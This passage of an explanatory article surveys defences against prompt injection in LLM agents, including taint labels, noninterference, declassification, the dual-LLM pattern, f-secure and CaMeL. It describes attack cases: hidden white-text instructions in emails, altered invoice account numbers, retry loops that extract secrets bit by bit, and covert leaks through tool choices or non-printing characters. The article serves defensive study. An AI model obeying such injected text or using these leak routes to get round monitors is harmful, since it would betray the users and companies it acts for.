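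Xu and colleagues also used the labels to shorten backward slices. A backward slice is the set of lines that can affect a chosen point in a program, and programmers use it to narrow down what they have to read. Removing the lines that fed only unused inputs shortened slices by an average of 23% in the 14 files where there was anything to remove, and by 1.1% across all 295 files. They checked all 70 deleted lines by hand and found that none contributed to an output.

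These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version, from March 2026, had 24 labels and 9,083 pairs from 4,154 Python files. It reported an F1 of 0.923 on 353 expert-annotated pairs, and slices that were 15% smaller on average in files with unused inputs.

### A summary, a yes or no, and a database query

Even when an input reaches the output, the harm an attacker can do varies with the form of the output. Among the 353 reviewed cases, attackers could reach the dangerous operation in 7 of the 8 where the model wrote shell commands and 52 of the 61 where it wrote program code. They could do so in only 4 of the 20 cases where it made yes/no decisions and none of the 11 where it wrote general summaries.

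SQL, the language of database queries, belongs with the commands and code. If a program prompts the model for a query that lists unpaid invoices and runs whatever comes back, an attacker who can steer the model can make it write a query that reads another table or deletes the invoices. The database executes the whole string, so the attacker can choose the operation as well as the data.

If the model can only answer yes or no, the programmer has already written both outcomes, and an attacker can only cause the wrong one. That is still serious if the question is whether to pay an invoice. Each answer can also reveal at most one bit of a secret, but 20 answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to identify any six-digit number.

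A summary can hold far more information, but it has no effect until a person or program reads it. If another model reads it, the summary can pass on the attacker's instructions.

The score of 0 out of 11 is no reason to consider summaries safe. With so few cases, even a true rate of 24% would produce no hits one time in twenty. The study also looked only at files with operations such as running code or querying a database, which summaries seldom reach. In the supplier agent, the dangerous operation is sending an email, and the agent emails a summary.

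### When the attacker writes the input

A security guarantee has to cover every value an attacker could have put in an input, so an analyst can't remove the input's mark just because it left no trace in the output of one recorded call. Removing the mark may be correct for that call alone. In an ordinary run of the supplier agent, for example, the email leaves no trace in the address, because the manager's address comes from the employee. But if an attacker adds one sentence in white type to the email, the email determines the address completely.

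In the boundary study, a model was meant to guess typical inputs from the source code, rather than inputs chosen to control the output. The reviewers, however, had to imagine an attacker. Of the 30 reviewed cases with the label "ignored", they judged that an attacker could reach the dangerous operation in four. Some of these may have had other labels too, in which case the method would have kept them. Xu and colleagues also mention a system prompt that the models had labelled as ignored, although it shaped the style of the output.

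The same gap affects the study's test on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. The researchers reproduced six of its prompt-injection vulnerabilities and applied their method before and after each repair. The method classified all twelve cases correctly. After the repairs, the model ignored the malicious text in five cases and refused to act on it in one. That is good evidence that the repairs stopped those particular attacks, but an attacker can try other wording.

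*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, examines attention, the mechanism through which a standard language model moves information from one position in the text to another. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and draws most on the tokens with the highest weights. The paper gives a proof, checked by computer in the proof assistant Lean, that small changes to an input cannot affect the output if no later position attends to that input. But models attend to every input at least slightly, so in practice this condition almost never rules out an input as a source of taint.

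They also proved that a very low weight is not enough. Their example has a single head that divides its attention between an input with value u and one fixed token. The input's share is

a(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

With β = 20 and u = −1, the share is about two billionths, so the input seems irrelevant. With u = 1, the share is almost 1, and the output changes. The input's own content determines how much attention it gets. Similarly, running the mailing-list program with `verbose` off did not show what would happen with it on. The researchers constructed similar examples for methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

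Such heads may be rare. In the open model Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 real flows they recorded had a weight of at least 0.01 in at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads. But those inputs were also guesses at ordinary values, so the finding is weak evidence about text optimised to escape notice.

Sightline, the tool they built, therefore offers a statistical guarantee. It records how strongly each head attends to an input, and a small classifier, trained on labelled calls, turns those weights into a score. To set the cut-off, the researchers take one real flow from each of n groups of related repositories, and put the scores in order. They choose a tolerated miss rate α and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, that is the tenth lowest. Then

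P(a new real flow scores below the threshold) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ α

On programs it had not seen, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary marks, depending on the model.

The inequality holds if shuffling new calls together with the calibration calls would make no statistical difference. Attackers break that assumption because they choose their inputs and can keep trying until one falls below the threshold. The miss rate could be 1% over ordinary calls and still be 100% on one carefully written email.

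Sightline did well on recorded AgentDojo attacks against an agent running on Qwen3-8B. Set to tolerate a 5% miss rate, it removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy forbidding consequential calls with untrusted labels then blocked all 34 of the attackers' calls. However, a defense with a true failure rate of 8% would still block all 34 about one time in twenty, and because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the tool.

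### Dropping the input along with its label

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use an estimate of which documents are unnecessary without having to trust it. They remove those documents and have the model answer again.

Suppose an agent looks up the population of New York City and finds two sources, one trusted and one not. The program first has the model answer with both. It then measures how likely the model finds that same answer when it sees only the trusted source. Let C be all the documents, and C′ those whose labels are no more restrictive than a candidate label L′. The program accepts L′ if

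U(C) − U(C′) ≤ λ

where U is a score that rises with the probability the model gives to the original answer, and λ is the loss the developer will tolerate. If the trusted source passes the test, the program discards the first answer, generates a new one from the trusted source alone, and labels it trusted.

The probability test can be wrong, and an attacker can manipulate it. The guarantee comes from ordinary code that controls what goes into the prompt. That code leaves out the untrusted source when the model generates the final answer, so text from that source cannot enter the answer. If the code drops a document that mattered, the answer gets worse but its label stays correct.

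Removing all the untrusted documents together also catches an instruction that an attacker sends in two emails. A test that removes one email at a time would miss the instruction's influence, because the remaining copy would keep the output the same. In the Sightline experiments, adding two extra copies of an input lowered a one-at-a-time test's score for telling used from unused inputs from at least 93 to between 54 and 69, where 50 is chance.

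A small leak remains because the program consults every document when it decides which to drop, so a dropped document can still affect that decision. With two possible labels, an observer who can tell which one the program chose learns at most one bit per answer. Over many answers, the leak could matter for secrets, as it does for yes/no questions.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2, a 2023 model family. In one test, the program had to find every minimal set of documents that contained the answer to a question. Each question came with 14 documents, which gave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets, and the program got the result exactly right for 86% of questions. Asking the larger Llama-2 model which documents it had used worked for only 13%, although current models would surely do better. With pairs of news articles, the smaller model found 57% of the possible label improvements, but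 in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. In a scheme that marks outputs without regenerating them, each of those errors would have been a false assurance. In conversations with a tool-using agent, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases.

None of this helps with the supplier's email, because the model has to see the email to summarise it, so the summary must stay untrusted. The approach suits the thank-you note better, since the model can write it just as well without seeing the account number.

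*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle at every step of an agent's work. Before each model call, a screener estimates which parts of the history the next step needs. The program joins the labels of those parts and hides any part of the history whose label the join does not cover. The model then uses the remaining history to choose its next tool call. If the tool's policy allows the joined label, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the program asks the user to confirm it.

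For the supplier task, a correct screener would mark the email as necessary. The request to send the summary would then be untrusted, and the employee would have to approve it. If the screener wrongly left the email out, the model would have nothing to summarise. A screening mistake can waste the user's time or leave the task unfinished, but it cannot let untrusted text steer a call that the program treats as trusted.

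The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores from an open model, and it was right on 81% of held-out examples. That accuracy would be alarming if the labels depended on the screener alone.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy, but it could not stop attacks in mislabeled text. In one office task, text that counted as the user's own, and was therefore trusted, contained a possible injection that RTBAS did not track.

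Zhong and colleagues measured how task completion changed when every suspicious call was refused without asking anyone. Under attack, the agent lost less than 1% of its utility with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it lost 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The Slack tasks were affected most, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to read a web page and act on it. The untrusted text is necessary in those tasks, so a better estimate would not remove its label.

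A separate test measured how often the program would interrupt the user about private data. Asking the user to confirm every call caused unnecessary interruptions in 11 of 37 hand-written tasks. RTBAS with the language-model screener caused them in 3, but in 4 others it silently hid private data that the task needed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, that screener also roughly doubled the running time, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds, and the cost, from 1.5 to 3.2 cents.

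Confirmation works only if the user can recognise a bad call. The employee might notice a request to send the supplier's account number to an unfamiliar recipient. But with the altered invoice, she would see a request to pay the right supplier the right amount, with one wrong number in it, and would probably approve it.

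## What it means for information not to flow

Labels track where text goes, so even if a program labels every text correctly and checks every label, an outsider may learn a secret from something that isn't text, such as whether an email arrived. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the definition of security. Most of the definitions that researchers now apply to agents are much older than agents.

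### A message with no secret in it

The following program lets a trading partner know whether a customer can afford an order:

```
1  if lookup_balance("Acme") > 10000:
2      send_email("partner@trade.example", "ok")
```

The balance is secret. The programmer typed the address and the text "ok", so a taint tracker finds no mark on anything that line 2 sends. But a partner who knows the program can tell whether the balance exceeds 10,000 by whether the email arrives. A partner who could rerun the program with different thresholds would eventually learn the exact balance.

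*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) distinguishes explicit flows from implicit ones. An explicit flow copies data, or something computed from it, to a destination, as line 2 would if it sent the balance. An implicit flow arises when a condition determines whether such an operation runs. It occurs whether or not the operation runs, so the missing email counts as an implicit flow.

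The lattice of labels also comes from this paper, where Denning derives it by requiring consistency. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it makes no sense to forbid copying a straight to c. Permissions must therefore be transitive, so a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, and an analyser can check a long program one line at a time. For a conditional, the analyser must also confirm that the condition's label may flow to every destination inside the branch. Line 1 tests a secret and line 2 writes to a public destination, so the analyser rejects the program before it runs.

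A run-time check can apply the same rule by giving a label to the program's current position. On entering line 2, the position takes on the label of the balance, and the monitor refuses to send. But this method has a gap when the labels of variables can change during the run. Denning shows it with a small program by J. S. Fenton, which looks like this when adapted to the balance:

```
1  low = False; rich = False
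2  if lookup_balance("Acme") <= 10000: low = True
3  if not low: rich = True
4  if rich: send_email("partner@trade.example", "ok")
```

Suppose the monitor makes a variable secret whenever the program assigns to it under a secret condition.

| Balance | `low` after line 2 | `rich` after line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | False, public | True, public | sends the email |
| 5,000 | True, secret | False, public | sends nothing |

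With a balance of 15,000, the program skips the assignment on line 2, so the monitor never raises the label of `low`. The variable `rich` ends up holding the answer with a public label. Denning repaired the run-time check with a little static analysis, having the compiler insert an instruction after line 2 that raises the label whether or not the assignment runs.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report the same gap in CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes a program of tool calls and an interpreter runs it with labels. Their language for agents, LLMbda, is stricter and stops a run that is about to change public state under a secret condition. In the example, this halts the program when the balance is 5,000, but the partner can still tell the two cases apart because the email arrives in only one of them.

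An agent's code may contain no `if` to inspect. Suppose the agent reads a confidential letter from the company's bank, then calls either `renew_contract` or `cancel_contract`, neither of which takes arguments. A supplier who receives a cancellation can guess that the letter contained bad news. The condition that selects the call is inside the model's computation, and the agent's code contains only `tools[name](args)`. Costa and colleagues accept that an attacker who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer a limited amount this way. Their confidentiality rule compares each argument's label with the list of people who can read the channel, so it has nothing to check in these two calls.

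The amount of information that tool choices can reveal is limited, but it isn't always small. Five calls with twelve tools allow 248,832 sequences, so someone who sees all five calls could in principle distinguish that many values of a secret, even if no argument contains secret data. An ordinary task would reveal far less. But an attacker who had hijacked the model could instruct it to use the tool names as a code.

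### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition that covers both kinds of flow. The definition was written for computers with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted, and let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

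⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′

Noninterference is a demanding condition. In one example, commands that create, change or delete a certain file must not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to that user that it does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

For programs, researchers usually vary the inputs instead of deleting commands. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), write m₁ =_L m₂ when two initial memories agree on everything public (the L stands for "low"). If out(m) is what an outsider sees when the program starts from m and finishes, noninterference requires that

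if m₁ =_L m₂, then out(m₁) = out(m₂)

In words, changing the secret inputs doesn't change anything an outsider can see. The two-line program fails this condition because it sends "ok" when the balance is 15,000 and nothing when the balance is 5,000, even if the rest of the starting memory is the same.

The formula also works for integrity, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". The supplier agent then has noninterference if rewording the supplier's email changes none of the agent's trusted actions, such as which tools it calls and where it sends the summary. A successful prompt injection violates this, because adding one sentence in white type to the email causes the agent to make an extra call to `lookup_account`.

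Because of the words "and finishes" in the definition of out(m), the definition compares only pairs of runs that finish. A program that halts on one secret value and carries on with another can therefore pass. Specialists call this version termination-insensitive, and Garby and colleagues note that most security guarantees are of this kind. It allows a leak of about one bit per run, which is usually harmless. But they found that CaMeL's interpreter sat inside an ordinary Python retry loop with no label tracking, so an attacker could have the program retried after each refusal and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

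In 1976, Denning described a similar danger, in which a program could break the rules on purpose and its owner could then read the secret from the record of aborted operations. Checking a program before it runs avoids this, because an unsafe program never starts.

### What a monitor can tell from one run

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs of a program, but a monitor observes only one. Suppose a second program looks up the balance and then sends "ok" whatever the balance is. Its email always arrives, so it reveals nothing about the balance. With a balance of 15,000, both programs make the same two calls in the same order, so a monitor that sees only the calls has to treat them alike. It must either allow the email and let the first program leak, or block the email and stop the harmless second program.

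Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved a general result about monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Let Π be the set of all runs that the program could produce. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy has the form

for every run r in Π, ok(r)

where ok is a test on a single run. To show that information-flow policies don't fit, Schneider considers the set of all conceivable runs. In that set every secret occurs with every output, so an observer learns nothing and the set satisfies the policy. If the policy were a test on single runs, every conceivable run would have to pass it, and so every smaller set of runs would satisfy the policy too. But one of those smaller sets contains only runs in which the email arrives exactly when the balance exceeds 10,000, and that set leaks.

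The test must also reject a bad step even if later steps could make up for it, and it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. A ceiling on payments is a safety property, but a promise that every customer who pays will eventually be served is not, because a monitor can stop a program but can't make it serve a customer.

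Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may be denied a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can normally block an agent's outgoing email, but it can often only observe incoming email.

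Monitors that aim to prevent information flow therefore enforce some other policy. It can be stricter, like Schneider's rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule, one for before the first read and one for after. File contents can't affect any message, because every message comes before the first read. But the same rule, applied to balances, would stop the harmless program that always sends "ok". Schneider points out that the strictest policy permits no runs.

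The theorem does not apply to static analysis, because a program's text describes all of its runs. An analyser can accept the program without the `if` and reject the one with it. Most of this advantage disappears with an agent, because the same loop can produce both behaviours, depending on the model and its conversation. To guarantee noninterference, the analyser has to assume that any secret the model has read may determine the next call. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read a secret, which is the same restriction as Schneider's rule about files and messages.

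### Explicit secrecy

The alternative is a guarantee that leaves out implicit flows, as taint trackers do. Programmers had used taint trackers for years without a general account of what a correct one guarantees. Schoepe and colleagues gave such an account, building on an earlier definition by Dennis Volpano.

Their method starts from a single run. It keeps the operations that changed data or produced output, and discards the conditions that selected them. This leaves a fixed list of operations, g. Let out_g(m) be the output of that list when it starts from memory m. Explicit secrecy requires, for every list that a run can produce, that

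if m₁ =_L m₂, then out_g(m₁) = out_g(m₂)

Noninterference compares two runs that may take different branches, while explicit secrecy replays one run's branch on both memories. When the balance is 15,000, the two-line program's list ends by sending "ok". Replaying that list from any other balance also sends "ok", so the program satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks information about the balance.

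One might expect explicit secrecy to be simply a weaker form of noninterference, but it also rejects some programs that noninterference accepts:

```
1  if balance == 0: send_email(partner, balance)
2  else: send_email(partner, 0)
```

The partner receives 0 in either case and learns nothing, so noninterference holds. But a run with a balance of zero produces the list "send the balance". Replaying that list with a balance of 5,000 sends 5,000, so explicit secrecy fails. A taint tracker would also stop this run.

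Schoepe and colleagues proved, for a simple programming language, that a program with explicit secrecy reveals nothing beyond the outcomes of its branch conditions. They also proved that if a standard run-time taint tracker allows a run to finish, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. The tracker is stricter than the definition, and blocks, for example, a program that outputs a secret number minus itself, even though the result is always zero.

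Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for their system, FIDES, as a practical trade-off between security and usability. The strength of such a guarantee depends on what the definition treats as data and what it treats as control. Schoepe and colleagues note that every program passes if everything counts as control, while counting everything as data results in a form of noninterference. An agent's conversation acts as both, because an account number in it can influence which tool the agent calls next and can also end up in the text of an email. A definition that treated the whole conversation as control would accept an agent that copies the number into an email to the attacker.

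### An assistant that answers meeting requests

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. If the assistant receives the same request in two runs, one in which the user is free on Tuesday and one in which she is busy, its replies differ. It therefore violates noninterference by doing what the user set it up to do. To satisfy noninterference, it would have to send the same reply whatever was in the calendar.

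It also fails the integrity version, because a stranger's email causes it to send a message it would not otherwise have sent. Any agent that answers mail from outsiders fails for the same reason.

Useful agents therefore need exceptions, which the theory has allowed for from the start. Goguen and Meseguer's paper includes a conditional form of noninterference, which bans interference only when the earlier commands meet some condition. They intended it for cases such as the authorised release of classified information.

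### Deliberate exceptions and their costs

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret data. Schoepe and colleagues define it in terms of what an outsider knows, which they represent as the set of secrets consistent with everything the outsider has seen. In the two-line program, the partner's set starts with every possible balance, and the email narrows it to those above 10,000. Declassification allows this set to shrink only at marked release events. For the meeting assistant, a programmer might write `declassify(free_slots(calendar))`. The reply could then contain the free times, but not the names of the people the user is meeting.

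Dongol objects that somebody has to write such a release policy for each task. The policy also describes what the agent may release but not what a prompt injection adds, so Dongol proposes comparing the agent with one whose model never obeys injected instructions. The guarantee also doesn't cover what people infer from the data after its release, which Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude from their approach. For example, a stranger who asks about every half-hour of the next three months can work out an outline of the user's working life from permitted releases alone.

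Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, and the invoice needed it before anyone could pay. Once the company has endorsed an account number because it matches the supplier's details on file, the rest of the program relies on that number, so the guarantee depends on that check. If a clerk had updated the file from an earlier fraudulent email, the numbers would match and the money would go to the attacker.

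LLMbda makes endorsement an explicit operation, so a reviewer can search the code for every place where it happens. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsement affects only integrity, so endorsing an account number does not make it public. FIDES can allow exceptions based on a value's type. For instance, a policy may accept a one-bit answer, such as yes or no, that a model has drawn from untrusted text. Garby and colleagues object that when a value passes this way in a given run, nobody can tell whether it is the intended exception or an attack.

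A release policy gives little protection if an attacker can decide when the program uses it. Robust declassification therefore requires that untrusted data not influence what the program releases. Costa and colleagues get a form of it by blocking consequential tool calls that depend on untrusted data, without restricting who may read what the calls send. If the employee begins by asking her agent to send the secret account number to the company's accountant, the monitor allows the call. Once the agent's model has read the supplier's untrusted email, the monitor refuses the same call.

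This rule blocks every reply from the meeting assistant, because a stranger's email triggers each one. The assistant can reply only if someone endorses the judgement that an email is a genuine meeting request, and the release is then only as robust as that judgement. Robust declassification also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A model that has read no untrusted text might still confuse two accountants with the same surname and send the number to the wrong one, yet Costa and colleagues assume that a release in a trusted context is intentional.

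## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

In the supplier example, a label check blocks the honest summary because the model that chose to send it had already read a stranger's email. Instead of relaxing the check, a developer can ensure that the model choosing the calls never reads the email. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a way to do this with two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

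### Two models and a controller

The privileged model is the agent's planner. It receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, sits between the two models. It runs the tools, stores each result under a variable name, and gives the privileged model only the name.

When the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email, the work goes like this:

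| The privileged model requests | The controller does | The privileged model then sees |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email`, latest from the supplier | Fetches the message and stores it as `$VAR1` | `$VAR1` is ready |
| The quarantined model, with "Summarise this: `$VAR1`" | Puts the email's text into the prompt and stores the reply as `$VAR2` | `$VAR2` is ready |
| `send_email` to the manager, with `$VAR2` as the text | Replaces the name with the summary and sends it | The email has gone |

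The quarantined model receives the whole email, including any instruction hidden in white type to look up the account number. It may follow that instruction, but it can only produce text, which the controller stores in `$VAR2`. The manager might get a strange summary, but nothing goes to the attacker, because the right-hand column is the same with or without the hidden instruction.

This also removes the false alarm. The request to send an email and the manager's address both come from a model that has read only trusted text. Only the body of the email is untrusted, so a rule that requires a trusted address allows the summary to be sent.

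Willison allows one exception to the use of variable names. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and pass it to the planning model. The controller withholds any other reply, even after several models have processed it, because a summary can still contain an injected instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo all the protection. Static analysis is well suited to finding such mistakes. Tool results and the quarantined model's output are the sources, the privileged model's prompt is the sink, and the code between them is an ordinary program. An analyser can look for a path from a source to the sink without any information about how either model behaves.

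### What the separation guarantees

Untrusted text can change what the variables contain, but for a given request and trusted data, it cannot change which tools the planner calls, the order of the calls, or the arguments the planner writes out itself.

In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) proved a version of this for a system called f-secure. Its planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format with five fields: a number, an instruction, the tool or model to use, the input, and the expected output. An input such as `{Data_output:1}` refers to the result of step 1 without showing it. A rule-based executor carries out the step, starting a fresh model if the step needs one. A security monitor stores the result and decides what the planner may read.

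The monitor checks results item by item and, unlike the controller above, lets trusted ones through. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify her manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues and one from an attacker. The planner reads the colleagues' emails and decides whether to notify the manager without seeing the attacker's email.

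To state the guarantee, let q be the request, π the list of steps carried out, and Q₁ and Q₂ two versions of all the information within the system's reach. If Q₁ and Q₂ agree on everything trusted, then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

This is the integrity form of noninterference, where only the list of steps counts as an output. It uses probabilities because a model may plan the same request differently each time.

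When a step fails, f-secure requests another from the planner. Suppose the planner is equally likely to choose either of two tools, and a malformed email makes the first one crash. The email then raises the probability that the completed list contains the second tool from 50% to 100%. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on the availability of tools, which may cover this case. *SPA* avoids the problem by calling the planner once per request and never reporting failures to it.

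The guarantee also depends on the text the planner is allowed to read. A user may paste an attacker's words into her own request. *SPA* treats the names and descriptions of third-party tools as dangerous, because planners normally read them before choosing a tool. If the employee tells f-secure to trust her regular supplier, an attacker who breaks into the supplier's mailbox can write directly to the planner.

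### Right calls, wrong values

The separation does not stop the attack with the altered invoice. The planner has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, then requests `send_payment` with those two variables, and the attacker gets the money. The theorem about f-secure still holds, since the attacker has changed only a value. *SPA* points out that f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments to every tool call.

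Untrusted text can also cause harm after the request that introduced it is finished. In an example from *SPA*, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and it can use that account number even if every later plan is correct.

An injected instruction can do similar damage by making the quarantined model give a false answer. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers had found in Willison's design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker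 through a normal call. Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which one of several emails contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

It is safest to assume that the attacker writes the quarantined model's reply. Dongol models the pattern this way, with the reply as a function that the attacker chooses. The function's inputs include everything in the query, so the reply can include any secrets the controller puts there. Suppose the agent drafts a reply to a supplier from the supplier's email and some internal notes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that such a draft could carry sensitive data in non-printing characters. The employee would see a polite reply, and the planned call would deliver the notes to the supplier's mailbox. Giving the quarantined model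 only the email would prevent this leak, but the reply might then be useless.

### Tasks whose steps are in the data

Keeping the planner ignorant also limits what the agent can do. Costa and colleagues describe a task by the user's request, the tools, and the set D of states the world might be in at the start. Let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve the task when the world starts in state d. The task is data independent if

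⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of requests works whatever the data turns out to be, and data dependent otherwise. Summarising the supplier's email is data independent because the three requests in the table above work for any email, as long as their arguments can be variable names.

Now suppose the employee asks the agent to do today's to-do items. The list might contain "pay the electricity bill" or "thank Anna for the flowers". The first needs `send_payment` and the second needs `send_email`, and a sequence that calls both would take an action nobody asked for. No sequence is right for both lists, so the task is data dependent. A strictly separated planner receives the same message, "`$VAR1` is ready", for either list, so any plan it makes will be wrong for at least one of them.

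If only the employee can write to the list, its text is trusted and the planner may read it. Costa and colleagues' FIDES hides a result only if the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's. Lists are harder to handle when coworkers, customers or incoming emails can add to them.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand. In numbers of tasks, their percentages come to:

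| Workplace | Variables alone are enough | Also needs a quarantined model | Data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel booking | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

They also tested a planner that could pass untrusted values along but could not look inside variables and had no quarantined model. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, no attack genuinely succeeded, compared with 152 successes against an ordinary agent loop. But without attacks, the planner completed an average of 47% of the tasks across the four workplaces, while the ordinary loop completed 84%. When they added a quarantined model and let the planner open variables, with no policy checking its calls, 21 attacks succeeded.

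One compromise is to let the planner read only very short answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. In FIDES, the quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker can still cause a false meeting to appear, but a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction such as "forward the inbox".

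For the to-do list, the quarantined model could choose from a menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. The agent would leave undone any item that needs an action not on the menu. Adding actions lets it complete more items, but also gives more choices to anyone who can write to the list. If the menu contains all twelve of the agent's tools and the planner follows the quarantined model's choice five times, an attacker can select any of the 248,832 sequences of tool calls that the separation was supposed to rule out.

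### Writing the whole program first

The dual-LLM pattern is one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for restricting agents. All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | Restriction | What untrusted data can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Results shown to the user |
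| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any data | The calls' arguments |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted data by variable name | The variables' contents |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before reading any data | Values in the program |
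| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Whatever remains in the context |

Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation addresses malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. The remaining patterns trade flexibility for protection in different ways. With map-reduce, an agent looking for this month's invoices can have a separate model answer yes or no for each file. A malicious file may be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect the answer about any other file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a fixed plan would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since strangers' emails should seldom determine which actions it takes. They add that those emails could still influence the recipients and text of the messages it sends.

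CaMeL, the DeepMind system that prompted Willison's second post, is their example of code then execute. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, in which the quarantined model is just another function. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
1  email = read_email("latest from Acme")
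2  bill = ask_quarantined("Find the account and amount", email, Invoice)
3  send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

`Invoice` specifies which fields the quarantined model should return. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches two tags to every value, one recording its sources and the other who may read it. On line 2, `bill` inherits the supplier as a source because the program computed it from `email`. These tags are called capabilities in CaMeL, but they work like the labels described earlier. Elsewhere in computer security, a capability is usually a reference that gives its holder the right to use something.

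Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their tags and returns allow or deny. A policy for `send_payment` could require the account number to come from the company's own records. This policy would block line 3 even for a genuine invoice. But the planner could have written a program that gets the account number from `lookup_account("Acme")` and only the amount from the email. The policy would accept that program, and the altered account number would have no effect, though the amount would still need its own limit.

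*SPA* notes that this protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Without any policies, CaMeL still fixes which tool calls are possible, but it doesn't stop a call from using a false account number or address.

Writing the program in advance also lets an analyser examine it before anything runs, which is impossible with FIDES because its planner chooses one call at a time. It uses fewer tokens, too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step.

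### Branches that an attacker can choose

A program can contain `if` statements whose conditions depend on untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) therefore defines control-flow integrity for agents as staying within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select among the plan's branches but cannot add a new one. A plan with three independent yes/no questions allows up to eight sequences of calls, and an attacker who controls the answers can choose any of them.

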